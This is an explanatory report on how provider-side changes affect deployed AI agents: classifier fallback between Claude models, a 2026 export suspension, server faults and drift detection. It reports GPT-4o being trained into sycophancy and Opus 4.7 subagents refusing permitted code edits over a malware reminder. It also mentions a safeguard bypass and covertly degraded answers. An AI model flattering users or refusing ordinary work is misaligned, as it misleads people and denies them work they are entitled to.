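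A harness that checked only for error codes could easily mistake a block in the API for a finished reply. According to the mid-June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the server returned the usual success code, with a field recording the refusal and often no text. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warned that no setting turned the fallback on for a whole account. Developers had to enable it in every request, including those from retry buttons and from subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates part of a task.

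One classifier blocked requests for the model's internal reasoning, which could also interfere with an operator's record-keeping. The November version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a "reasoning" field in a tool's inputs as a common trigger. The physiotherapy practice might add such a field to check later why the agent had cancelled a booking. Anthropic recommends no substitute model for this kind of refusal, so the practice would have to rewrite the prompt, though it could still ask for a short explanation.

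If an operator had tested an agent on Opus 4.8 on 8 June, the results still applied the next day as long as the agent stayed on that model. After a move to Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, the results covered only tasks that Opus handled from beginning to end. An operator who moved could also no longer tell clients that the provider stored none of their messages, because Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

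The 5 per cent average is also a poor guide to any particular kind of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. Some testers withheld their private questions because of the 30-day rule. Evaluation software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lets users name fallback models for a test, so the resulting score may reflect both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

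### A ten-step task with another model at step six

Suppose a web design studio maintains a client's online shop with an agent that runs on Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The studio has given the agent a written rule never to change the payment page without the client's approval. Each week the agent works through ten steps.

1. Read the client's instructions and recent emails.
2. List the shop's add-ons.
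3. Look up new versions.
4. Note which updates the client has approved.
5. Back up the shop.
6. Read a security notice about one add-on and decide what it affects.
7. Install the updates.
8. Check that the pages load.
9. Write a report.
10. Email the report to the client.

The work is harmless, but at step six the prompt contains a notice about a software vulnerability. The cybersecurity classifier flags it, and Opus 4.8 answers.

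Opus 4.8 may then do the rest of the task as well. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's servers send later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that took over, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. In June this did not apply to streaming requests, in which the reply arrives piece by piece, so a harness that used streaming could have had Fable 5 back at step seven. It now applies to both streaming and non-streaming requests. Anthropic does not guarantee sticky routing and warns developers that its servers may try the original model again at any time. If a subagent handled step six, only that subagent would switch models.

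The following table shows what the studio could find in its records if sticky routing worked and the harness did not use streaming.

| Record | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named in the request | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| Model named in the response | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Handover marker in the response | No | Yes | No |
| List of attempts, `usage.iterations` | No fallback entry | Fable 5 declined, Opus 4.8 answered | Opus 4.8 answered |

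The studio's settings and request log would show Fable 5 for all ten steps. A record of tool calls would show that the agent had installed an update, but not necessarily which model had issued the call. The handover marker appears only at step six, so someone counting markers would conclude that Opus 4.8 had answered once, when it had answered five times. With streaming, the opening part of a reply can name Fable 5 even though Opus 4.8 finishes it. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend relying on the list of attempts at the end of each response. The harness has to save that list for every step so that the studio can check later which model answered.

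Testing each model separately would not show whether they can share a task. For example, a client might approve every update except those to the payment page, and Fable 5 might record this at step four as "updates approved 3 March". Both models pass the studio's test when they do the whole task alone, because Fable 5 rereads the email before installing anything and Opus 4.8 writes a longer note that mentions the exception. But when Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5 at step six, it relies on the short note and changes the payment page.

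This failure is hypothetical, but the substitute model can receive less information than the first model had. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed reply, Opus 4.8 receives only the text of the partial reply. Since Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 also cannot read the first model's reasoning from earlier steps. The API therefore removes that reasoning, which may leave Opus 4.8 with a record of the agent's actions but not the reasons for them.

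If Opus 4.8 keeps a ten-step task once it takes over, it can take over at any step from the second to the tenth, which gives nine mixed runs in addition to the two that use a single model. If the models can pass the task back and forth, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and testing each model separately covers two of them.

Repeating the ordinary test would not help much. If 5 per cent of runs involve a handover, thirty runs will include an average of 1.5 handovers and have a 21 per cent chance of including none. The studio would do better to save the history of several Fable 5 runs after step five and have Opus 4.8 finish them. It could also have the harness block changes to the payment page until a person approves them, which would work in all 1,024 sequences.

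Another option is to leave the fallback off. The agent would then stop at step six, after making a backup but before installing anything, and someone would have to finish the job. That is safer for the payment page, but the shop would keep the vulnerable add-on until someone noticed.

According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a request to Fable 5 may now fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Developers can name the substitute themselves or use a "default" setting, in which Anthropic chooses one based on the type of refusal. Anthropic does not publish the default choices for each model and may change them, so an operator who uses this setting cannot be sure they have tested the model that will handle a rerouted request. Flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 also fall back to Opus 4.8, although *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that this happens less often than with Fable 5.

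### Weaker answers without notice

The original system card also disclosed a safeguard for requests that Anthropic judged to be about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness, and the limits would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

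Anthropic named three possible methods. It could alter the prompt before the model received it. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to steer its output. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trained weights to change the model's behavior. With the third method, flagged requests would run on weights that other requests did not use, even though both went to `claude-fable-5`. The snapshot's name would then no longer identify all the trained weights behind an answer.

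Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. That could still be a large share of those organisations' requests, at least 30 per cent if they sent an average amount of traffic. AI developers probably send more than average, which would make the share smaller.

Anthropic's reason was that its models could help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would stop those most willing to break the terms. Critics were suspicious because the aim also suits Anthropic commercially.

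Critics objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several of their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI companies exaggerate risks to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical research that relies on AI. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports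 similar worries about academic research.

Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. It revised the system card on 11 June, two days after launch. The apps now sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and showed a notice, while the API refused them and gave a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard at first. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it would have needed more time to make one robust. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this type of refusal altogether.

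This involves a trade-off, because Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false alarms as it refined the new classifiers. An operator is still better off with a false alarm that the harness can record, because the operator can count visible refusals, complain about them or choose another model. But when an answer is slightly worse than it should be, the operator can only guess why. The public learned about the hidden limits because Anthropic had described them on page 13 of a 319-page document, and critics objected within hours of the release.

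The web studio's test results from 10 June would still have been valid after the change, because its agent does not develop language models. A small laboratory that had tested Fable 5 on training software could not have told whether a poor answer meant that Fable 5 lacked the ability or that Anthropic had limited it. Nor could it have repeated the test to find out, because after the change such requests received either an answer from Opus 4.8 or a refusal.

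### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive cited national security authorities and barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

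Anthropic said the letter did not explain the concern in detail. The company later said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic's statements help explain why officials might have been worried. The company had kept the first Mythos-class model from the public in April because of its cybersecurity abilities. It described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. At launch, Anthropic said that probably no developer could rule out every broad bypass, and that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. A government that had just heard of a weakness and did not yet know how serious it was could reasonably want to limit access while it investigated.

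Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could produce the results in the report. It argued that applying this standard to every company would nearly halt the release of new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

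Anthropic later tested several weaker models and reported that they could match what Fable 5 had done. If so, those results added little danger, though that doesn't rule out someone extending the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Their view of the old safeguards supports Anthropic's objection, but it was reported by Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the outcome.

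The directive applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An American firm with only American staff lost access to the model too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need their own controls on users' nationality.

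IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status notice, posted at 8:50 pm Eastern time, three and a half hours after the directive arrived. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude, withdrew the models for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request. Both notices were rated "minor".

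Requests for `claude-fable-5` now failed. Sessions already under way ended in an error at the agent's next step. Software that had used Fable 5 by default started new sessions on a different model. If the studio's agent had just finished step seven, it would have installed the updates but not checked that the shop still worked.

Anthropic's servers use the fallback that the studio had set up only when a safety classifier declines a request. They return other errors to the harness unchanged, so the fallback would not have saved the task. The studio needed a spare model configured in the harness itself, or somebody to change the settings on a Friday evening.

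Opus 4.8 was the obvious fallback, but IsDown lists elevated errors on it 73 minutes after the status notice and several more incidents over the following days. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports another 42 minutes of errors on 17 June. Customers moving from Fable 5 may have overloaded it, but neither source gives a cause, and other Claude models had errors before the suspension.

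Switching to another provider would not necessarily have avoided the government's concern either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In a commercial dispute like Cursor's, by contrast, a rival provider could take over the work.

An operator's Fable 5 test results from 11 June did not apply to the agent running on 13 June, if one was running. Earlier tests on Opus 4.8 were useful again if the instructions and tools had not changed since. Tests of spending caps, blocked tools and other controls that did not depend on the model were also useful.

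### The return on 1 July

The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, and the cloud companies were to follow. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce. Subscribers on most plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits to use it.

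Anthropic had trained a new classifier while the model was unavailable. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement did not give a new figure for the share of sessions affected.

Even a small change in the classifier can affect many long tasks. Suppose it flags each step of the studio's task independently with probability p. The chance that it flags at least one of ten steps is

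1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If p is 0.5 per cent, about 5 per cent of tasks involve a handover, and if p rises to 1 per cent, nearly 10 per cent do. These rates are invented, and flags probably cluster, since one security notice can affect several steps. But a studio that does mostly technical work would very likely have seen more mixed runs in July than in June.

The studio's results from 30 June were for whichever model it had used as a substitute. Anthropic announced a new classifier but no new weights, so the studio's results from before the suspension were still reasonable evidence of how Fable 5 wrote reports or followed instructions when a request wasn't flagged. They no longer showed how often the agent would finish a task on Fable 5, how long it would take or what it would cost.

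Some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse. More frequent handovers to Opus 4.8 could have given them that impression even if Fable 5 had not changed. A user who had saved the list of attempts from each response could have checked whether handovers had increased.

Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of bypasses, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Severity depends on how much capability a technique unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the problem. That is sensible for security, but it means an operator may not be able to test an urgent classifier change before it reaches the agent.

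## Provider errors: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic chose to filter and reroute requests to Fable 5, but providers also change their services by mistake. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. In August and September, faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse, and in March and April 2026 its coding agent, Claude Code, declined in quality. Both companies later published detailed explanations of the causes, but each had reason to understate the damage.

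### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

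To train such an update, OpenAI first shows the model examples of good responses. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores each answer with several reward signals, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that the changes each looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

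OpenAI has not published the weighting it used, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If signals that favour pleasing answers make up a share w of the total, then

honest = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

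The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.375. Two changes that each add 0.2 to w are harmless separately, but together they bring w to 0.4, and training then favours flattery.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of behaviour found no problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. But users may well like being flattered, so that comparison had the same weakness as the thumbs-up signal. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive.

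OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted.

OpenAI watched users' reactions over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) dates the company's first website statement to the night of 29 April. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected users to notice little difference.

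Agents that reached GPT-4o through the API may have escaped the update. OpenAI's account discusses only GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which used a custom version of the model, as Willison (2025) points out. An agent that requested a dated snapshot was probably unaffected, but one that used an alias that follows ChatGPT's model, as `chat-latest` does now, could have received the update. This would matter most to an operator who used the model to review tool calls, because a model trained to please might approve calls it should have refused.

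### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's errors in 2025 came from the systems that run its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September, none of which involved retraining a model.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's router started mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests of ordinary length to servers the company was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. Those requests got worse answers. The fault affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much more common on 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent.

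About 30 per cent of active Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during this period. Some had many, because the router tended to keep a conversation on the server where it had started. The error rate also varied by seller, peaking at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

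The third fault was in the sampling logic, which normally ignores very unlikely tokens and picks at random from the rest. A large model runs on dozens of chips, which have to compare results to find the most likely tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the chips sometimes dropped the most likely token because different steps of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision, and it added a workaround.

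In late August 2025 Anthropic rewrote this code, fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

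If a patient asks the physiotherapy practice for a Thursday appointment and the model gives "Thursday" a probability of 97 per cent, the sampling logic should almost always choose it. If the bug removes that token, the agent may book Tuesday, and the harness would accept the booking because Tuesday is a valid date. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4.

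Anthropic was slow to find these faults for several reasons. Its benchmarks did not pick up the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's routine change.

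A small test by an operator would probably have done no better. If 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted, a test of 200 messages would include one or two of them on average, and the model might still answer those correctly. The inbox agent described earlier makes 96 checks a day. If it had run on Sonnet 4 and been misrouted at that rate, about 18 of its checks would have gone to the wrong servers before the problem grew on 29 August.

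On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's status notice, which listed the routing error as resolved on 4 September. But according to the post-mortem, the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own service until 16 September, or Amazon's until 18 September. An operator who retested an agent as soon as the notice appeared might still have been testing the faulty system. Anthropic also added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September (*Model output quality*, 2025).

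### Claude Code in spring 2026

The complaints in 2026 concerned Claude Code, which combines Anthropic's models with Anthropic's own harness. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Users disagreed about what had changed, partly because Anthropic had made several changes within a few months.

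| Change | When | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 decides how much to reason about each task | From early February | Reasoning setting, introduced with a new model |
| Claude Code stops displaying the model's reasoning | February | Display only, according to Anthropic |
| Default reasoning effort falls from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Reasoning setting |
| Claude Code repeatedly deletes earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Bug in the harness |
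| A new instruction limits the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Hidden instruction |
| Opus 4.7 becomes available | 16 April | Model |

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to the lower effort setting, the deleted reasoning and the length limit. It says the API was unaffected, so an OpenClaw agent that used an API key would not have been affected by any of the three. They did affect the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents. An operator who built on that toolkit depended on Anthropic for part of the harness as well as the model.

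Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. The company announced the change to users within the program. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the new default.

The reasoning was deleted because of a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning at every turn, so that the model has a record of why it took each action. Anthropic wanted to remove old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the program removed all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. As a result, Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also stopped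 caching from working, which Anthropic believes explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's daily use of the program. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions at Anthropic. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

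The length limit was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final response. Anthropic tested this instruction for several weeks and found no decline. It later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

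Some outside estimates were much larger. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47 per cent fall in code quality. She also cites tests by Veracode, another security firm, in which Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52 per cent of tasks, compared with 51 per cent for the much older Opus 4.1. The Veracode figures compare models and provide little information about the effect of Claude Code's three faults. The two estimates measure different things, so neither gives a reliable size for the decline.

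Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models had not caused the problems, which fits Anthropic's account. A customer could have used Opus 4.6 throughout March and still received less reasoning, lost the reasons for earlier decisions, or both.

Anthropic's first explanations covered only part of this. Cherny, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, described hiding the reasoning as "a UI-only change". Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that he had also pointed to the February and early March changes in how much the model reasoned. Anthropic gave the full explanation on 23 April. Nolan writes that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been open with users.

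The release notes would have helped only a little. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code records the return to high effort on 7 April, but only for API, cloud, Team and Enterprise users. The entry for 10 April lists dozens of fixes but does not identify the one that stopped the program from deleting reasoning. The entry for 16 April does not mention the new length limit.

### Did a safety reminder make agents refuse to edit code?

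Another complaint from the same month concerned a hidden reminder to look for malware. According to rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, Claude Code added the reminder to every file the model read. The article traces the complaint to GitHub issue 49363, whose author ran five subagents on one coding task. Three refused to edit the code because of the reminder, while the other two finished the work.

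A second user described the same problem in *Regression*, a Hacker News discussion of the bug. This user used Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent for the customer. Claude checked each file and found no malware, but still stopped because it interpreted the reminder as prohibiting all edits. Anthropic charged for the failed sessions.

These two accounts are reasonable evidence that the refusals happened, but not of how common they were. The cause is less certain. The article suggests that earlier models applied the ban on edits only to malware, whereas Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally and applied it to every file. This explanation is plausible, and would mean that a new model changed the effect of an old instruction. But Anthropic has not confirmed it, and its post-mortem does not mention the reminder.

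The article also makes at least one mistake. It says Anthropic marked an earlier form of the bug as fixed in February, in version 2.1.92, but the changelog dates that version to 4 April and lists no such fix.

### From fault to repair

The next table compares the errors for which the provider has published dates. Days run from the start of the fault to its repair.

| Error | Start | First user reports | Provider's acknowledgement | Repair | Days |
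|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Within three days | 29 April | 28–29 April | 5 |
| Claude, wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Early August | By 9 September | 4 September; complete on Anthropic's service by 16 September | 30–42 |
| Claude, nonsense tokens | 25 August 2025 | Late August | By 17 September | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude, token selection | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Late August or September | By 9 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9–18 |
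| Claude Code, lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon after release | Announced at the time; called a mistake on 23 April | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | During earlier complaints | 23 April | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code, length limit | 16 April 2026 | During earlier complaints | 23 April | 20 April | 4 |

The GPT-4o update and the nonsense tokens were easy for users to recognise, and the providers fixed both within about a week. The length limit lasted only four days, probably because Anthropic was already investigating other complaints when it added the limit. The routing error lasted much longer because it affected few requests at first and had no distinctive symptom. The lower effort setting also lasted more than a month. Anthropic knew exactly what it had changed but needed time to accept that users disliked the change.

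An unattended agent keeps working during these delays. In thirty days the inbox agent makes 2,880 checks, and most of its replies may go unread. An agent may send an English email containing a Thai word that a person could have corrected first. If Claude forgets an earlier decision, a programmer may notice, but an agent would act on whatever it still remembers.

The deleted-reasoning bug was especially bad for agents that wait. Suppose the letting agency's agent runs on the Claude Agent SDK and needs someone to repair a boiler. It rules out one plumber because he is not certified to work on gas, asks another for a date, and waits two hours for an answer. By then the session has been idle long enough to trigger the bug. If the second plumber is busy, the agent may return to the first, because it no longer has its reason for rejecting him.

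The date of the acknowledgement matters too, because an operator needs to know when a fault was active to check what the agent did during it. Anthropic fixed the deleted-reasoning bug on 10 April but did not explain it until 23 April. For those thirteen days the letting agency's agent would have been working properly again, and the agency would have had no particular reason to check its earlier work and find the uncertified plumber.

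### Is central repair faster?

After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer, quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, argued for keeping models where their provider can fix them centrally. If the model had been open source, he said, "you can't roll these things back".

OpenAI's response supports him. The company replaced the faulty model for hundreds of millions of people in about a day, which thousands of small operators could not have done. If 135,000 operators each ran their own copy, and half of those who still had the faulty version replaced it each week (an invented rate), more than 8,000 would still have it after four weeks.

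However, before a provider can replace a faulty version, someone has to notice the fault and find its cause. In August 2025, this took Anthropic most of the repair time. Users were complaining early in the month, but the company did not open an investigation until late August. It then deployed a fix for the routing error within days, but the fix took almost two more weeks to reach all of its own service.

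Central control also spreads mistakes quickly. OpenAI released the faulty GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users in two days. Operators with their own copies would have installed it at different times, and cautious ones could have waited to see how it worked for others. They could also have kept the old version and restored it themselves, which Roetzer's argument overlooks. One participant in the Hacker News discussion had done something similar by staying on Opus 4.6 and an older version of Claude Code while others tried the new one.

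Staying on an old version also has risks. An operator who had frozen Claude Code on 1 April would have kept the deleted-reasoning bug after Anthropic fixed it. Freezing the version would also not have helped with the server faults of 2025, which affected models whose names and weights had not changed. Operators had to wait for Anthropic to fix those faults or move to another seller of the same model.

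Both companies promised to catch such errors sooner. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, let bad behaviour block a launch and announce even subtle updates. In September 2025 Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use. The Claude Code faults still got through six months later, and testing the API alone could not have found them because they were in the harness. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly, release changes more gradually, and have more of its own staff use the same version that customers receive.

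On 23 April 2026 Anthropic also reset the usage limits of all subscribers, which gave them back some of the capacity they had lost. The reset could not undo the mistakes their agents had already made. To find them, an operator would have had to search the agent's logs for sessions between 26 March and 10 April that had been idle for more than an hour, and check every action after the idle period.

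## Detecting unannounced model changes from outside

In most of the cases so far, operators learned what had changed from the provider, sometimes weeks later. An operator who does not want to wait can send the service the same requests at intervals and compare the answers. But a language model can answer the same request differently even when nothing has changed, so the test has to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. It also has to be cheap enough to repeat.

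### The 2023 study of GPT-4

The best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), gave the same tasks to two named versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a number was prime 84.0 per cent of the time in March and 51.1 per cent in June. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. GPT-3.5 improved on the prime test over the same period, from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. In July 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 might have become worse at some tasks, although most metrics had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

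*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that people were mistaking changed behaviour for lost ability. In the study's first version, every number on the prime test was prime. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that GPT-4 had mostly guessed in both months, answering "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They also noted that the programming test marked a correct program as a failure if the model had added any other text to it.

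The figures above come from an October 2023 revision, in which Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers they had drawn at random. The March model got about 70 per cent of these right, so it was not answering "prime" every time. But many of these numbers would have had obvious factors such as 2 or 5, whereas the critics had removed any number with a factor below 30. The March model could probably recognise an easy composite without being able to do the full check.

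Changed behaviour can break an agent even if the model has lost no ability. The June result was partly due to GPT-4 no longer following the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. A harness that expects only a program may also fail when the model adds an explanation, even if the program is good. However, OpenAI had named and dated both versions, so the study did not detect an unannounced change.

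### How log-probability tracking works

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to look for unannounced changes using log probabilities. Before a model outputs any text, it gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A log probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. For example, a token with a probability of 60 per cent has a log probability of −0.51, and one with a probability of 9 per cent has −2.41. Some providers return these values for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

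Log probabilities reveal changes that may not show in the text. If the probability of "Thursday" falls from 97 to 90 per cent, the agent will still usually write "Thursday", and the operator would have to read many replies to notice a difference.

Log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the service is, can alter the results. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, each token's log probability fluctuated around an average. Their method therefore compares averages from two periods.

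1. Send the letter "x" and request one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. Repeat this until there are N samples from each period.
3. List every token that appears in any sample. If a token is missing from a sample, use the lowest value in that sample, because the true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences across all tokens.
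6. Pool the 2N samples, split them at random into two groups of N, and repeat the calculation many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Step 5 gives

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods.

Here is an example with invented numbers, four samples from each day and three tokens.

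| Token | Monday's samples | Average | Friday's samples | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50, −0.54, −0.48, −0.52 | −0.51 | −0.71, −0.69, −0.74, −0.70 | −0.71 | 0.20 |
| "It" | −1.60, −1.55, −1.62, −1.59 | −1.59 | −1.30, −1.34, −1.27, −1.33 | −1.31 | 0.28 |
| "X" | −2.40, −2.46, −2.37, −2.41 | −2.41 | −2.52, −2.55, −2.49, −2.56 | −2.53 | 0.12 |

S is (0.20 + 0.28 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.20. There are 70 ways to split eight samples into two groups of four. Monday's values do not overlap with Friday's for any token, so only the real split and the same split with the days swapped give a difference as large as 0.20. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference this large if nothing had changed, is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03.

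That may be good enough for a single comparison, but an operator who ran the test every hour and treated any p-value below 0.05 as an alarm would get about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule for live services. They compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so the difference in the example would not have counted.

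### Accuracy and cost

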